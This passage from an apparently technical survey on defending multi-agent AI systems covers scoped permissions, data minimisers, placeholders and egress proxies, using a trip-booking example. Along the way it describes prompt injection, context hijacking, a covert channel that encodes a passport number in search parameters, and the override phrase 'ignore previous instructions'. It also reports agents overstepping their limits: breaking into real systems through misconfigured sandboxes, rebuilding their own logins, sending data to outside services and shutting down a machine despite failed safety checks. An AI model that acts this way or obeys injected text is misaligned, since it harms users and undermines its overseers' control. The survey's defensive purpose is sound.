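### Counting permissions that are missing or unnecessary

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured permission grants directly. It used 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company. Each request is labeled with the fewest permissions it needs out of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

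Noyan's system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids it in combination with another permission. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 requests and tested it on another 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model that was given six examples in its instructions.

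| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| At least one necessary permission missing | 21% | 11% |
| All necessary permissions present | 79% | 89% |

With so few tasks, the true share of RoBERTa-large's grants that lack a needed permission could be between about 14 and 30 percent. The last row is only an indirect measure of task success, because no agent carried out the tasks.

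Noyan then weighted each permission from one to three by how dangerous it was and compared the system with an agent that always holds all 15. Role limits alone removed 27.9 percent of the weighted total. Adding the classifier, with stricter settings for dangerous permissions, raised this to 84.4 percent. This is strong evidence that a grant for each task can be much narrower than a grant for each role. But the percentage also rises when the system removes permissions a task needs, and at this setting 23 percent of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

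The rules against combinations removed no further permissions, because the classifier's grants contained no forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to every permission a department's role allowed, the rules blocked 6 to 31 percent of legitimate tasks in three departments. Almost all of these tasks used only one permission of the forbidden pair. The rules would probably work better if the mediator applied them when an agent tried to use both permissions, although Noyan hasn't tested this.

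Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Noyan blames the permissions more than the classifier. The single permission to read databases caused a quarter of the excess grants because it covers both harmless and sensitive data. A trip mediator would have the same problem with a permission called "web access", so its grants should name fare sites and operations.

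Unnecessary permissions, like unnecessary inherited state, are harder to notice than missing ones. It therefore makes sense to require more certainty before allowing a child agent to make payments than before allowing it to search fares.

### Deriving the grant from trusted text

Noyan tested only legitimate requests and warns that the classifier will grant too many permissions if an attacker has altered the task description. The mediator should therefore derive a child's permissions from trusted text, before the child reads anything else. Progent's initial policy follows this rule, since the model that writes it receives only the user's request and the tools.

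The child's task description comes from the parent, which may already have read hostile text, so the mediator should start from the traveller's own words and treat the parent's description as a proposal. If the traveller asked for flights to Oslo and the parent requests a child that can read email, nothing in the traveller's request supports the email permission.

Tool descriptions can also mislead the model that writes the grant. Parkinson and colleagues list them among the material an attacker may control. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of tools the task needed. The mediator should offer the model only tools that someone has reviewed.

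The rule suits the ticket search because the traveller's request states the route, dates and number of travellers. It works badly when the user doesn't know in advance what the task involves. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". From this request alone, the model can permit only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent must then read the inbox, look up the user's Slack name and post a message, but a strict mediator would block these actions.

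Taking the new permissions directly from the email would let the task continue but remove the protection. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. That instruction and Alice's list both arrive as tool results, and the model can't reliably tell which one the user supports. Progent therefore treats Alice's list as a reason to request more permissions, and someone must approve the request.

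Such tasks are common. Ma and colleagues sort requests into those that specify everything, those that name the action but leave details to be found, and those that leave the action itself open. They say that people typically leave at least the details to the agent. Attacks succeeded much more often when the action was open. In *AgentDyn*, Li and Wen (2026) criticise earlier benchmarks for leaving out open-ended tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks that require planning during the run. A mediator that never accepts anything from outside text would look safer on such tasks partly because it would finish fewer of them.

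Zhou and Zhang note that outside information can inform a decision without granting authority. For example, a fare site can supply details of the booking the traveller requested, but it cannot authorise a new kind of action, such as installing an app to get a discount. The traveller's request should also determine how much money may be paid and who may receive it, as in AgentCap's check on recipients.

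### When the child needs more

If the child agent handling the ticket finds a cheaper fare on a site it isn't permitted to use, the mediator can refuse access, ask the traveller, or end the child and create another with new permissions.

Refusal is the simplest response and usually causes the traveller little trouble. When Progent refuses a call, it returns the reason to the agent with a prompt to try another way. Claude Code does much the same, but after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If no user is present, the program ends. This limit prevents a hijacked agent from trying variations indefinitely.

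Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to handle extra requests without asking the user each time. The owner sets a small baseline of permissions and a wider outer limit. The agent can request anything between the two for a short period, and each request draws on a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions and repeated requests use more of the budget, and the agent can save some of it by returning a permission early.

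The cost also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent would hold, the proposal multiplies the cost by

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent may not have all three listed properties. The system applies a multiplier of 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and always refuses the third. A property still counts after the permission expires, because what the agent read may still be in its context. A ticket child that has visited fare sites therefore counts as exposed to untrusted content until the system discards its context.

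Nobody has tested this scheme yet, and its rule that children inherit their parent's properties conflicts with the split. The trip parent has private data and can pay, so its ticket child would already have two of the three properties and could not read a fare site. An exception would be reasonable for a child that demonstrably starts without the parent's data and permissions.

Asking the traveller makes sense for another fare site, which adds a site the child can contact but no new secret. The mediator should word the question itself, because an attacker may have written the child's reasons. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that an outside verifier could also check a proposed transfer of permissions when the delegating agent can't judge it well. The user would then get fewer questions, but the verifier would become part of the trusted computing base.

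The mediator should create a new child if the extra permission involves secrets or payment. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an agent that is later asked to summarise issue 745. Erasing the agent's context and predicting a new policy is secure but loses the earlier work. Keeping the context preserves that work, but the agent's permissions then change while its context still contains untrusted text. Starting a new child after a ticket search loses little, because it needs only the chosen flight and a few details, which the mediator can check and pass on.

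### From search to booking

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes such a change of permissions for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The user gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a budget of $5,000. Atlas lets a flight agent, Skyway, search for flights and hold seats, with a limit of $1,500. Other agents hold hotel rooms and restaurant tables.

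Atlas then shows the user the complete plan. So far, the user has authorised only holds, so Atlas can't pay or let its child agents pay. If the user approves, Atlas revokes the tokens for searching and holding and issues short-lived tokens for booking, with more precise amounts. The user can cancel everything at any point by revoking Atlas's own token. The proposal contains no measurements of how well this works.

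Its weakness is that Skyway receives the booking token after reading search results. Hostile text in those results would still be in its context when it gained the power to spend money. A mediator for the trip to Oslo should instead end the search child and create a booking child. If the traveller picks a flight for 312 euros, the two grants could be:

| Field | Search child | Booking child |
|---|---|---|
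| Data | route, dates, number of travellers | chosen flight, names, passport numbers |
| Operations | search | reserve that flight and pay once |
| Destinations | fare sites A, B and C | the airline |
| Spending | none | exactly 312 euros, charged through the mediator |
| End | when the traveller chooses a flight | after payment or ten minutes |

The booking child never needs the card number, because the mediator makes the charge. The child has no contact with the fare sites, but it does read the airline's pages, which also come from outside and could contain hostile text.

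Permitting only the exact amount also offers some protection against false search results. If a hijacked search child reported a price of 200 euros for the 312-euro flight, the mediator would refuse the airline's higher charge. But an honest price increase to 319 euros would also stop the booking, and the traveller would have to approve again. Permitting a small margin would avoid some interruptions but would let a dishonest seller charge the full margin.

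### How much the user's approval is worth

Wider grants and bookings depend on the user's approval. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and its August figure was 97 percent. Most requests are probably harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. But when Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 percent of the time, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command.

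Anthropic's study of paid testers measured carelessness more directly. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers blocked 143 and the auto mode classifier blocked 937. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers also became less careful over a session, blocking about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

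The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own code. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, and each saw only one planted command. People with their own files or money at risk might look more closely. Anthropic published the results when it made auto mode the default.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user didn't explicitly request, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

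In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action did at least as well as the model. They saw only 18 requests, about everyday matters such as spending money, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study saw many technical commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

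For the trip, the mediator should ask the traveller to approve only the booking, and should show the flight, dates, airline, price and refund terms in plain language. It should generate this summary from the same details it will enforce, so that a misled parent agent can't describe one purchase and make another. Fixed limits should still apply after approval. If spending is capped at 400 euros and only the named airline can be paid, a traveller who approves without reading could end up with the wrong ticket, but an attacker could not empty the account.

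## What the parent may tell the child

A narrow grant stops the ticket child from fetching the passport number, but the parent can still include the number in the task message. The parent usually writes this message as free text, and it may already have read the passport scan, the calendar and the card details. Premise 5 requires the message to contain no withheld data.

A parent trying to be helpful can break this premise by accident if it tells the child everything it knows about the traveller. Hostile text that the parent has read can also make it give the child the number deliberately. A passing mention of the hospital appointment is enough to break the premise, even if the parent doesn't copy a stored field.

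### How often agents pass on too much

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures how often one agent gives another more information than the recipient needs. The researchers had noticed the problem in a hospital system, where a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but had sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. Someone who checked only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

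The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and company administration, and half of them involve no attacker. A typical task comes with 29 sensitive fields, and experts judged three of them necessary. Two agents share the work, and a run counts as a leak if one unnecessary field gets through. In 4,979 runs with five models from 2024, messages between the agents leaked 68.8 percent of the time and final answers 27.2 percent. The rate for messages ranged from 28.1 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2 percent with Mistral Large.

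Messages leaked about as often without an attacker (in 69.3 percent of runs), which suggests that most leaks were ordinary oversharing. It is less certain how common oversharing is, because a separate test of four agent frameworks, also without attackers, found leaks in only 28 to 35 percent of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but their own breakdown shows that those attacks had almost no effect.

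Telling the agents to protect privacy mainly reduced the leaks that the user could see. In one comparison, this cut leaks in final answers from 48 to 19 percent, but leaks between agents and in shared memory only from 31 to 29 percent. Searching messages for known secrets also missed most leaks. Exact matching found 8 percent, and adding patterns for items such as card numbers raised this to 18 percent. Most of the missed leaks were paraphrases, such as a mention of diabetes treatment in place of the diagnostic code. A mediator could therefore catch a passport number copied digit for digit, but it would probably miss a mention of the hospital appointment.

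A program that removed every unnecessary field from messages and shared memory did much better. In 120 tasks, it reduced leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, while task completion fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent. The benchmark specified which fields were necessary, but a real mediator has to work that out.

### What a list of secret fields leaves out

A sub-task may need a field that another does not, so a list of secrets is not enough to decide what the parent may tell the child. Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, judged by the norms of the setting. It describes a flow by its setting, its sender, its recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms of the exchange, such as a promise not to pass it on.

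For example, the airline needs the passport number to issue a ticket, but a fare site doesn't need it for a search. A list of secret fields would either block the number in both cases or allow it in both. Travel dates aren't secret from a fare site, but posting them publicly would let burglars know when the house is empty. A mediator that follows the theory therefore has to judge the field, the recipient and the purpose together. It can't enforce the terms after disclosure, because it doesn't control what the airline does with the number.

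The theory also doesn't supply the norms. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) had a language model decide which of 26 personal fields were appropriate to share in each of eight tasks. No field was appropriate in all eight. Most answers were sensible, but the model also approved telling a job interviewer about holiday preferences, on the grounds that an employer has to plan shifts.

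### Filtering the data before the child receives it

AirGapAgent is an early design for a filter that chooses which data an agent receives. It addresses an attack called context hijacking, in which an outsider invents a situation that would justify disclosure. In one example, an agent booking a restaurant table receives a message claiming that aliens are invading and that revealing the user's age will save the Earth. The agent might have refused a plain request for the user's age, but it accepts the invented context and discloses it.

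The design splits the agent in two. Let t be the user's task, U the user's data and q the outsider's question. A model called the minimiser, M, selects

U_min = M(t, U),

and a second model answers q using only t and U_min. The question is not an input to M, so no wording of it can enlarge U_min. If the outsider has a legitimate need for more, the agent must ask the user.

An ordinary agent using Google's Gemini Ultra withheld 94 percent of the private data when the outsider asked directly, but only 45 percent under context hijacking. With the minimiser, the agent withheld 97 percent under attack. But the minimiser also removed some useful data, so without an attack, the share of appropriate questions the agent answered correctly fell from 99 to 89 percent.

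The minimiser needs a precise description of the task. In a version of the test without hijacking, Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a general area, such as recommendations, instead of the specific task. Protection fell from 96.8 to 68.6 percent on average, and from 95.0 to 53.2 percent for holiday ideas. The design also assumes that the task comes from the user. If an injected parent could describe the ticket search to the minimiser as "issue the tickets", the passport number would look necessary. The mediator should therefore take the description of the sub-task from the traveller's own request, as it does when it writes the grant.

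### AgentSandbox and the trip to Paris

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, put a minimiser into a complete parent-and-child design called AgentSandbox. Their example is a user who asks for a five-day trip to Paris:

1. The persistent agent, which corresponds to the parent, receives the request. It keeps the user's long-term profile and has no direct contact with outside services.
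2. The data minimiser intercepts what the persistent agent sends and passes on only the data that the task needs.
3. An ephemeral agent, which corresponds to the child, contacts the flight and hotel services. The system creates a new one for every task.
4. An input-output firewall compares each message to or from those services with fixed rules and an expected format.
5. A response filter checks the ephemeral agent's result before the persistent agent reads it. The system then discards the ephemeral agent, along with any hostile text it has read.

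In the example, a compromised flight search returns a note with an instruction to pay the attacker $500. The firewall stops the note because it doesn't fit the expected format. A compromised hotel service then tries to obtain the user's social security number, but the ephemeral agent never received it. This second attack fails only if the minimiser withheld the number. The minimiser follows prompts that the system revises automatically to balance privacy against task success, so it could start sharing too much if sharing helps the tasks succeed.

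The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the model. The results for its travel tasks were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 55.7% | 27.1% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't need | 75.0% | 66.4% | 10.7% |
| AgentSandbox | 80.0% | 67.9% | 7.1% |

AgentSandbox completed an average of 82.0 percent of tasks without an attack and 65.0 percent under attack across all four task groups. On average, 4.3 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 44.4 percent without a defence.

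With only 20 travel tasks, the rise from 75 to 80 percent is a single task. Removing unneeded tools was enough to get most of the security gain on these tasks. The test used one style of injection and measured whether the attacker's instruction took effect. It shows that the five components work together, but it didn't measure how often private data gets past the minimiser.

### Making data less precise

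When the child needs only part of the information in a field, a minimiser that passes or blocks whole fields either reveals too much or withholds something the child needs. A hotel search may depend on whether a guest is an adult, but not on the guest's exact age. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a data firewall that can replace a value with a less precise one. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and an age becomes "adult".

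In their setting, an assistant deals with a company's agent on the user's behalf, much as a child agent acts for its parent. The data firewall is a language model between the user's records and the assistant. It receives only the retrieved record and a set of rules for the topic, so nothing the company's agent writes can influence it. The 109 lines of travel rules block passport details and spending history, turn budgets into ranges and allow dietary needs through. Another model wrote the rules from example conversations with and without attacks.

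The researchers tested this on *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark with more than 800 attacks that unfold over several turns of an otherwise cooperative conversation. With GPT-5, 88.5 percent of the privacy attacks on travel planning succeeded without protection and 29.3 percent with the data firewall alone. Adding a second firewall, which reduces the company's messages to fixed fields, lowered this to 7.8 percent. The less precise data did no measurable harm to the plans, which covered 98.8 percent of the required parts with the data firewall alone and 96.6 percent without protection.

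Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their system with an adaptation of AirGapAgent. Attackers obtained private data in 67.3 percent of attempts against the adaptation and 5.5 percent against the two firewalls. This comparison overstates the benefit of less precise data, because the second firewall accounts for part of the difference. The adaptation also received a very broad task that included activities, restaurants and insurance, which may explain why attackers obtained data unrelated to travel in 64.6 percent of attempts. That explanation fits Bagdasarian and colleagues' finding about vague tasks.

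With both firewalls in place, most of the remaining leaks came from the rules. Some rules allowed too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Others allowed a free-text field that contained private details. A calendar is likely to cause the same problem on the trip, because an entry's title can reveal private details even if "busy until 2 May" is harmless. The mediator should pass on only the busy times.

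### A form that code fills in

A filter based on a language model can misjudge a sentence. Fixed code can be more reliable if the parent sends structured messages instead of sentences. In Cui, Li and colleagues' *Maris* (2025), agents exchange messages with a named type and a set of fields, such as a date or a whole number. Fixed code checks that the sender may use that type and that every field holds the right kind of value. It then compares the message with the policy and can block it, mask certain fields or issue a warning.

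One test of Maris uses a travel system in which a planner works with separate agents for flights, hotels and data analysis. Every agent receives every message, so without Maris the hotel agent received the passport number, date of birth, nationality and frequent flyer number in all 20 tasks. With Maris, it received none of them and every booking still succeeded, but the tasks took 9.3 percent longer.

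The starting leak rate of 100 percent reflects the shared conversation. A parent that writes to each child separately would probably leak less often. The travel policy also checks only a message's type and recipient. For example, it forbids sending the hotel agent any message of the type used for customers' flight information, but it doesn't check the contents of permitted text fields. If the hotel form had a text field for special requests, the planner could put the passport number there and the message would pass.

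The form for the ticket child should therefore have no text fields. It needs two airports from a fixed list, two dates and the number of travellers. Code should also fill it in, because a parent that chooses the values can hide a secret in them. If the parent can produce N different forms, each form can carry up to log₂ N bits. Suppose an injected parent can choose among 365 departure dates, 30 lengths of stay and 1,000 price limits. Each form then carries up to

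log₂(365 × 30 × 1,000) ≈ 23.4 bits.

A nine-digit passport number contains log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9 bits, so two innocent-looking searches could send it to a fare site set up to decode them. This attack requires both a hostile site and a prompt-injected parent, but no check on individual fields would detect it. If the code instead copies the dates and price limit from the traveller's request, the parent can choose only whether and when to search.

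A form can't express needs that its designer didn't foresee, such as avoiding a particular airport because of a bad experience there. This rarely matters for a ticket search, because the parent can keep such preferences to itself and apply them to the flights it gets back. But a child that has to ask a hotel about step-free access needs free text, and the mediator then has to rely on a filter.

### Secrets that the parent never reads

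The mediator can store the passport number and give the parent a placeholder, such as "passport_1", so the parent never reads the number and can't reveal it. The parent can plan with the placeholder, which does no harm if it turns up in a task message. The mediator inserts the real number only when the booking request goes to the airline. OpenSSH protects its signing key in a similar way.

Abdelnabi and colleagues' second firewall also uses placeholders, but to prevent names from influencing the assistant as instructions. For example, it replaces the hotel name "ignore previous instructions" with "hotel_3". A lookup table restores the name when the assistant replies to the company's agent. The mediator must restore a passport number only for the airline and only in the passport field, because restoring it in every outgoing message would expose it to other recipients.

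This is the strongest of the remedies for passport and card numbers, because it works even if hostile text controls the parent completely. But the mediator has to capture the number before the parent reads it. That is easy if the user types the number in a separate entry box, but the mediator is more likely to miss a number typed in the middle of a chat message.

The parent may also need to know something about the hidden value, such as whether the passport is valid for the whole trip. The mediator can answer yes or no, but it should accept only a fixed set of questions. If the parent could pick any number and ask whether the passport number is above it, 30 answers would reveal all nine digits.

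Placeholders don't help with information that the parent has to understand. To plan around the hospital appointment, the parent needs to know when the travellers must be back, but not why. For the trip, the mediator should therefore use placeholders for the passport and card, a form for the ticket search, and a filter only for the sub-tasks that need free text.

### When harmless fields identify the traveller

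A message that contains no secrets can still identify a person. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an email address often reveals the owner's name and sometimes suggests their gender and ethnicity. An observer may also be able to identify someone by combining several fields that each reveal little.

Information theory offers a way to estimate this. If a share p of people match a value, learning the value supplies −log₂ p bits. A value that half of all people match supplies one bit, and each further halving adds another. Singling out one person among eight billion takes log₂(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 33 bits. For several fields x₁ to xₙ, the total is

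−log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each later term is based on the share among people who already match the earlier fields. Otherwise the calculation would count related fields twice.

The table applies this to the trip. The shares are invented for illustration, on the assumption that 200,000 different people fly from Lisbon to Oslo in a year. The traveller also has a price limit of 340 euros and a dietary need that one person in a thousand has.

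| Field | Exact value | Share | Bits | Less precise value | Share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Lisbon to Oslo | 200,000 in 8 billion | 15.3 | the same | the same | 15.3 |
| Departure | 3 May | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | any of 14 days | 14 in 365 | 4.7 |
| Length of stay | 7 nights | 1 in 8 | 3.0 | 6 to 8 nights | 3 in 10 | 1.7 |
| Party | two adults | 2 in 5 | 1.3 | the same | the same | 1.3 |
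| Price limit | 340 euros | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 400 euros | 1 in 5 | 2.3 |
| Diet | rare need | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | left out | – | 0 |

The exact values supply about 44 bits, far more than the 33 needed. On these assumptions, route, dates and party size alone would leave about 27 possible people, but adding the diet would almost certainly single out the traveller. The less precise values supply about 25 bits, which leaves about 180 possible people.

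Even if these details single out one person, the fare site would still need another source to link them to a name, such as a customer database or a social media post about the trip. The site may also receive information that isn't in the message, such as the network address of the traveller's computer, which adds further bits of identifying information.

Leaving out the diet saves ten bits and doesn't make the search worse, because fares don't depend on meals and the booking child can request the meal later. Rounding the price limit up to 400 euros saves 3.3 bits. The child then returns some flights that are too expensive, and the parent discards them. The seller also learns less from a vaguer limit about how much the traveller is willing to pay.

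Giving the child less precise dates withholds about five bits but can make the search much worse. Fourteen departure days and three lengths of stay give 42 pairs of dates. Unless the fare site can show a whole month of prices at once, as some can, the child has to run 42 searches to be sure of covering the right pair. If it instead asks for the ten cheapest trips in the period, the results might not include any for 3 to 10 May. That would be acceptable to a traveller with flexible plans, but not to one who has already paid for a hotel.

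Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their data firewall has this weakness, because it makes each field less precise without calculating what the fields reveal together. They argue that a less precise value always reveals less than the exact one. This is true when the filter and the firewall disclose the same fields, but a filter that leaves out the diet reveals less than a firewall that discloses "has a food allergy".

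A mediator could add up the bits itself and refuse a message that exceeds a limit, if it had reliable figures for how common each value is. It would have to keep one total across all the children, since two of them might contact the same site. The limit would apply mainly to the search, because the airline needs the exact dates and names to issue the tickets. Searching with vague dates would still keep the exact dates from the fare sites that the traveller doesn't book with.

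## Limiting the child's network access

Even a carefully filtered task message gives the ticket child some private information, such as the route and rough dates, and a hostile page can contain instructions for where to send it. Premise 6 therefore requires that the child be able to reach only permitted destinations. The mediator enforces this by controlling egress, the network traffic leaving the child's environment.

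### How a proxy confines the child

The usual method gives the child's environment no route to the internet. Its only connection leads to a proxy, a program outside the environment that makes requests on the child's behalf. A fare search then works as follows:

1. The child's browser or script sends its request to the proxy.
2. The proxy compares the destination with the list in the child's grant and refuses anything else.
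3. If the list includes the site, the proxy opens its own connection, adds any login details the request needs and records the decision.
4. The proxy passes the site's reply back to the child.

A script that ignores the proxy and tries to connect directly gets nowhere, because no other route exists.

When traffic is encrypted, the proxy can usually see which host the child is trying to contact, but not which page, or whether the request uploads something. To check those, it has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again for the site. Microsoft's *Control egress*, a guide to the company's sandboxes, describes three levels of inspection. Only full inspection supports refusing requests by default and setting rules for specific pages. With inspection switched off, traffic bypasses the whole policy, including any list of hosts.

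Full inspection also blocks traffic other than web requests and DNS lookups, which turn a site's name into a network address. A designer should check what happens to those lookups, because a query for a name under an attacker's domain can reach the attacker's server, and the name can contain data.

The proxy should also refuse requests to addresses inside the local network. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking private addresses, administrative services and cloud metadata endpoints unless the agent clearly needs them. A metadata endpoint is an address that programs on a rented cloud machine can query for information about that machine, often including credentials. On the traveller's own computer, the same rule stops the child from reaching the home router.

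A child may be able to reach more of the network than its designer intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later Anthropic assessment describe four cases in which the company told Claude models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected and they broke into real organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, but according to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs used that access to act against real people and organisations.

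Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. A trip mediator can do the same by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the new environment. It should do this before the child starts, since Microsoft's guide advises waiting a few seconds for a new policy to take effect.

### Keeping credentials outside the child

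The ticket child may need a credential, such as a key for a paid fare service or a login that shows members' prices. A list of allowed destinations doesn't protect the credential well. Mehta and Agarwal (2026) point out in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that a thief would often have a stolen credential sent to a site the agent must be able to reach. For example, an agent that works on GitHub could publish its GitHub key there.

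Mehta and Agarwal are engineers on Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. They redesigned it after four mistakes, none of which involved an attacker. In an early test, its GitHub login expired. The agent read the source code of the program that controlled it, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete it and saved the new credentials in its files. Another time, it had to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it sent the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It also found a customer's secret in some code, repeated it in its report and stored a copy in memory with a reminder not to use it. Finally, it shut down a virtual machine even though the logging service had failed partway through five required safety checks, because the situation resembled an earlier one where that had been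 safe.

Microsoft's main change was to move the agent's code and tools into a microVM whose outgoing traffic is refused by default. The agent can still try to upload a screenshot, but the request doesn't get out.

For credentials, Microsoft uses handles. A tool asks for a login in the usual way but receives a meaningless string. When the tool sends a request containing this handle, the proxy checks that

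- the tool call that asked for the handle is still running,
- the request goes to the exact destination approved for that call,
- the operation is the approved one, and
- nobody has used the handle before.

The proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential only after that. The credential never enters the microVM, so nothing there can copy it. For example, the ticket child could receive a handle for one search on fare site A. If a hostile page caused the child to send the handle to an attacker, the attacker would have a string that no site accepts.

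Handles protect only the credentials that the proxy manages. A reply from a permitted site can contain other secrets, as the customer's code did, and Microsoft is still testing a filter that removes them before the model reads the reply. Handles also don't prevent an agent from doing harm with access it was given. The agent had permission to shut down the virtual machine, and Microsoft now requires human approval for every change the agent makes to a production system.

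A customer's own installation may not be this strict. According to Microsoft's network documentation, the default for customers is "Unrestricted", which Microsoft recommends only for short-lived test environments without sensitive data. Customers can also route the sandbox's traffic through their own network, but according to Microsoft's network requirements, some built-in tools and connectors run outside the sandbox and use a different route. A company that monitored only its own network would miss those requests.

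### Three airlines or the open web

Suppose a child agent shopping for a plane ticket may visit only three airlines' sites. The mediator can easily enforce this limit, which keeps the child from loading hostile pages elsewhere on the web. But if the three airlines charge at least 240 euros and a fourth sells the trip for 190, the child won't find the cheaper ticket.

Even a short list takes some work to write, because an airline's page may load some of its content from other hosts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to the company's programming agent Codex, warns that finding the right domains can take trial and error. The guide offers a ready-made list of about 70 domains that programmers often need. This list saves effort but provides weak protection against leaks, because it includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store data.

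A child with access to the open web can compare every airline, but it can also contact an attacker's server directly. The mediator should grant this access only if the child holds nothing worth stealing, which means no credentials, files or stored memory, and only a vague description of the trip. The mediator should also restrict the child to reading pages, since a hijacked child without secrets could still post spam or attack other sites.

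The traveller's private details are still useful for choosing among the fares. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a developer guide, suggests doing such work in two phases. The first phase searches the public web without private data, and the second uses private data without the web. For the trip, each phase could have its own child:

| | Search child | Selection child |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The open web, for reading only | None |
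| Data | Lisbon to Oslo, early May, two adults | The fares found, busy times from the calendar, the exact budget |
| Credentials | None | None |
| What a hostile page could do | Learn the rough plan and supply false fares | Influence the choice through text in the fares |

Neither child has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The selection child still needs a model, which the mediator can call for it. The company that runs the model therefore receives the private details.

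The order of the phases matters because an agent that has already read private data can leak it through a web search. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent reads a customer's record and then looks up the customer's company on the web. A page in the results contains hidden instructions, and the agent includes the record in its next search query. The query itself sends the data out, so the leak doesn't require a tool for sending messages.

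The same leak could occur if the selection child found no suitable fare and wrote a new search for the search child. The mediator should instead have the selection child pick from fixed options, such as searching a day earlier, a day later, with a stopover or not at all. Picking one of four options reveals at most two bits of information, whereas a written search could include the hospital appointment.

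Another solution is to give the agent saved copies of web pages. In OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting for ChatGPT users who handle sensitive data, browsing works only with cached content. OpenAI says that no live browsing request leaves its network, so an attacker's site receives nothing. An agent with private data can therefore read the web, but the pages may be out of date and the shopping features don't work. A traveller could find out which airlines fly to Oslo, but not today's fares.

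### How data leaves through a permitted site

A child restricted to trusted sites can still leak data, because every request sends something to the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which an agent puts private data into a web address and the site records the address in its logs. This can happen while the agent loads an image in the background, and the user may see nothing unusual in its answer. *Silent Egress* (2026) therefore measures leaks from the network traffic instead of the agent's text. The proxy's log makes the same measurement possible for the ticket child.

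Trusted sites can also redirect a visitor to another site, which a program that checks only the first address will miss. The proxy catches the redirect if the child's browser follows it, because the browser then makes a second request. But the proxy can't detect when a trusted site contacts the other address itself and passes on what the child sent.

A trusted service may also store data where an attacker can collect it, as Anthropic learned from one of its own products. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how the company confines the code that its agents run:

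| Product | Where the code runs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | No access to files on the user's computer |
| Claude Code, for programmers | A sandbox on the user's computer | Can change files only in the working folder and has no network access by default |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Can see only the folders shared with it and reach only listed domains |

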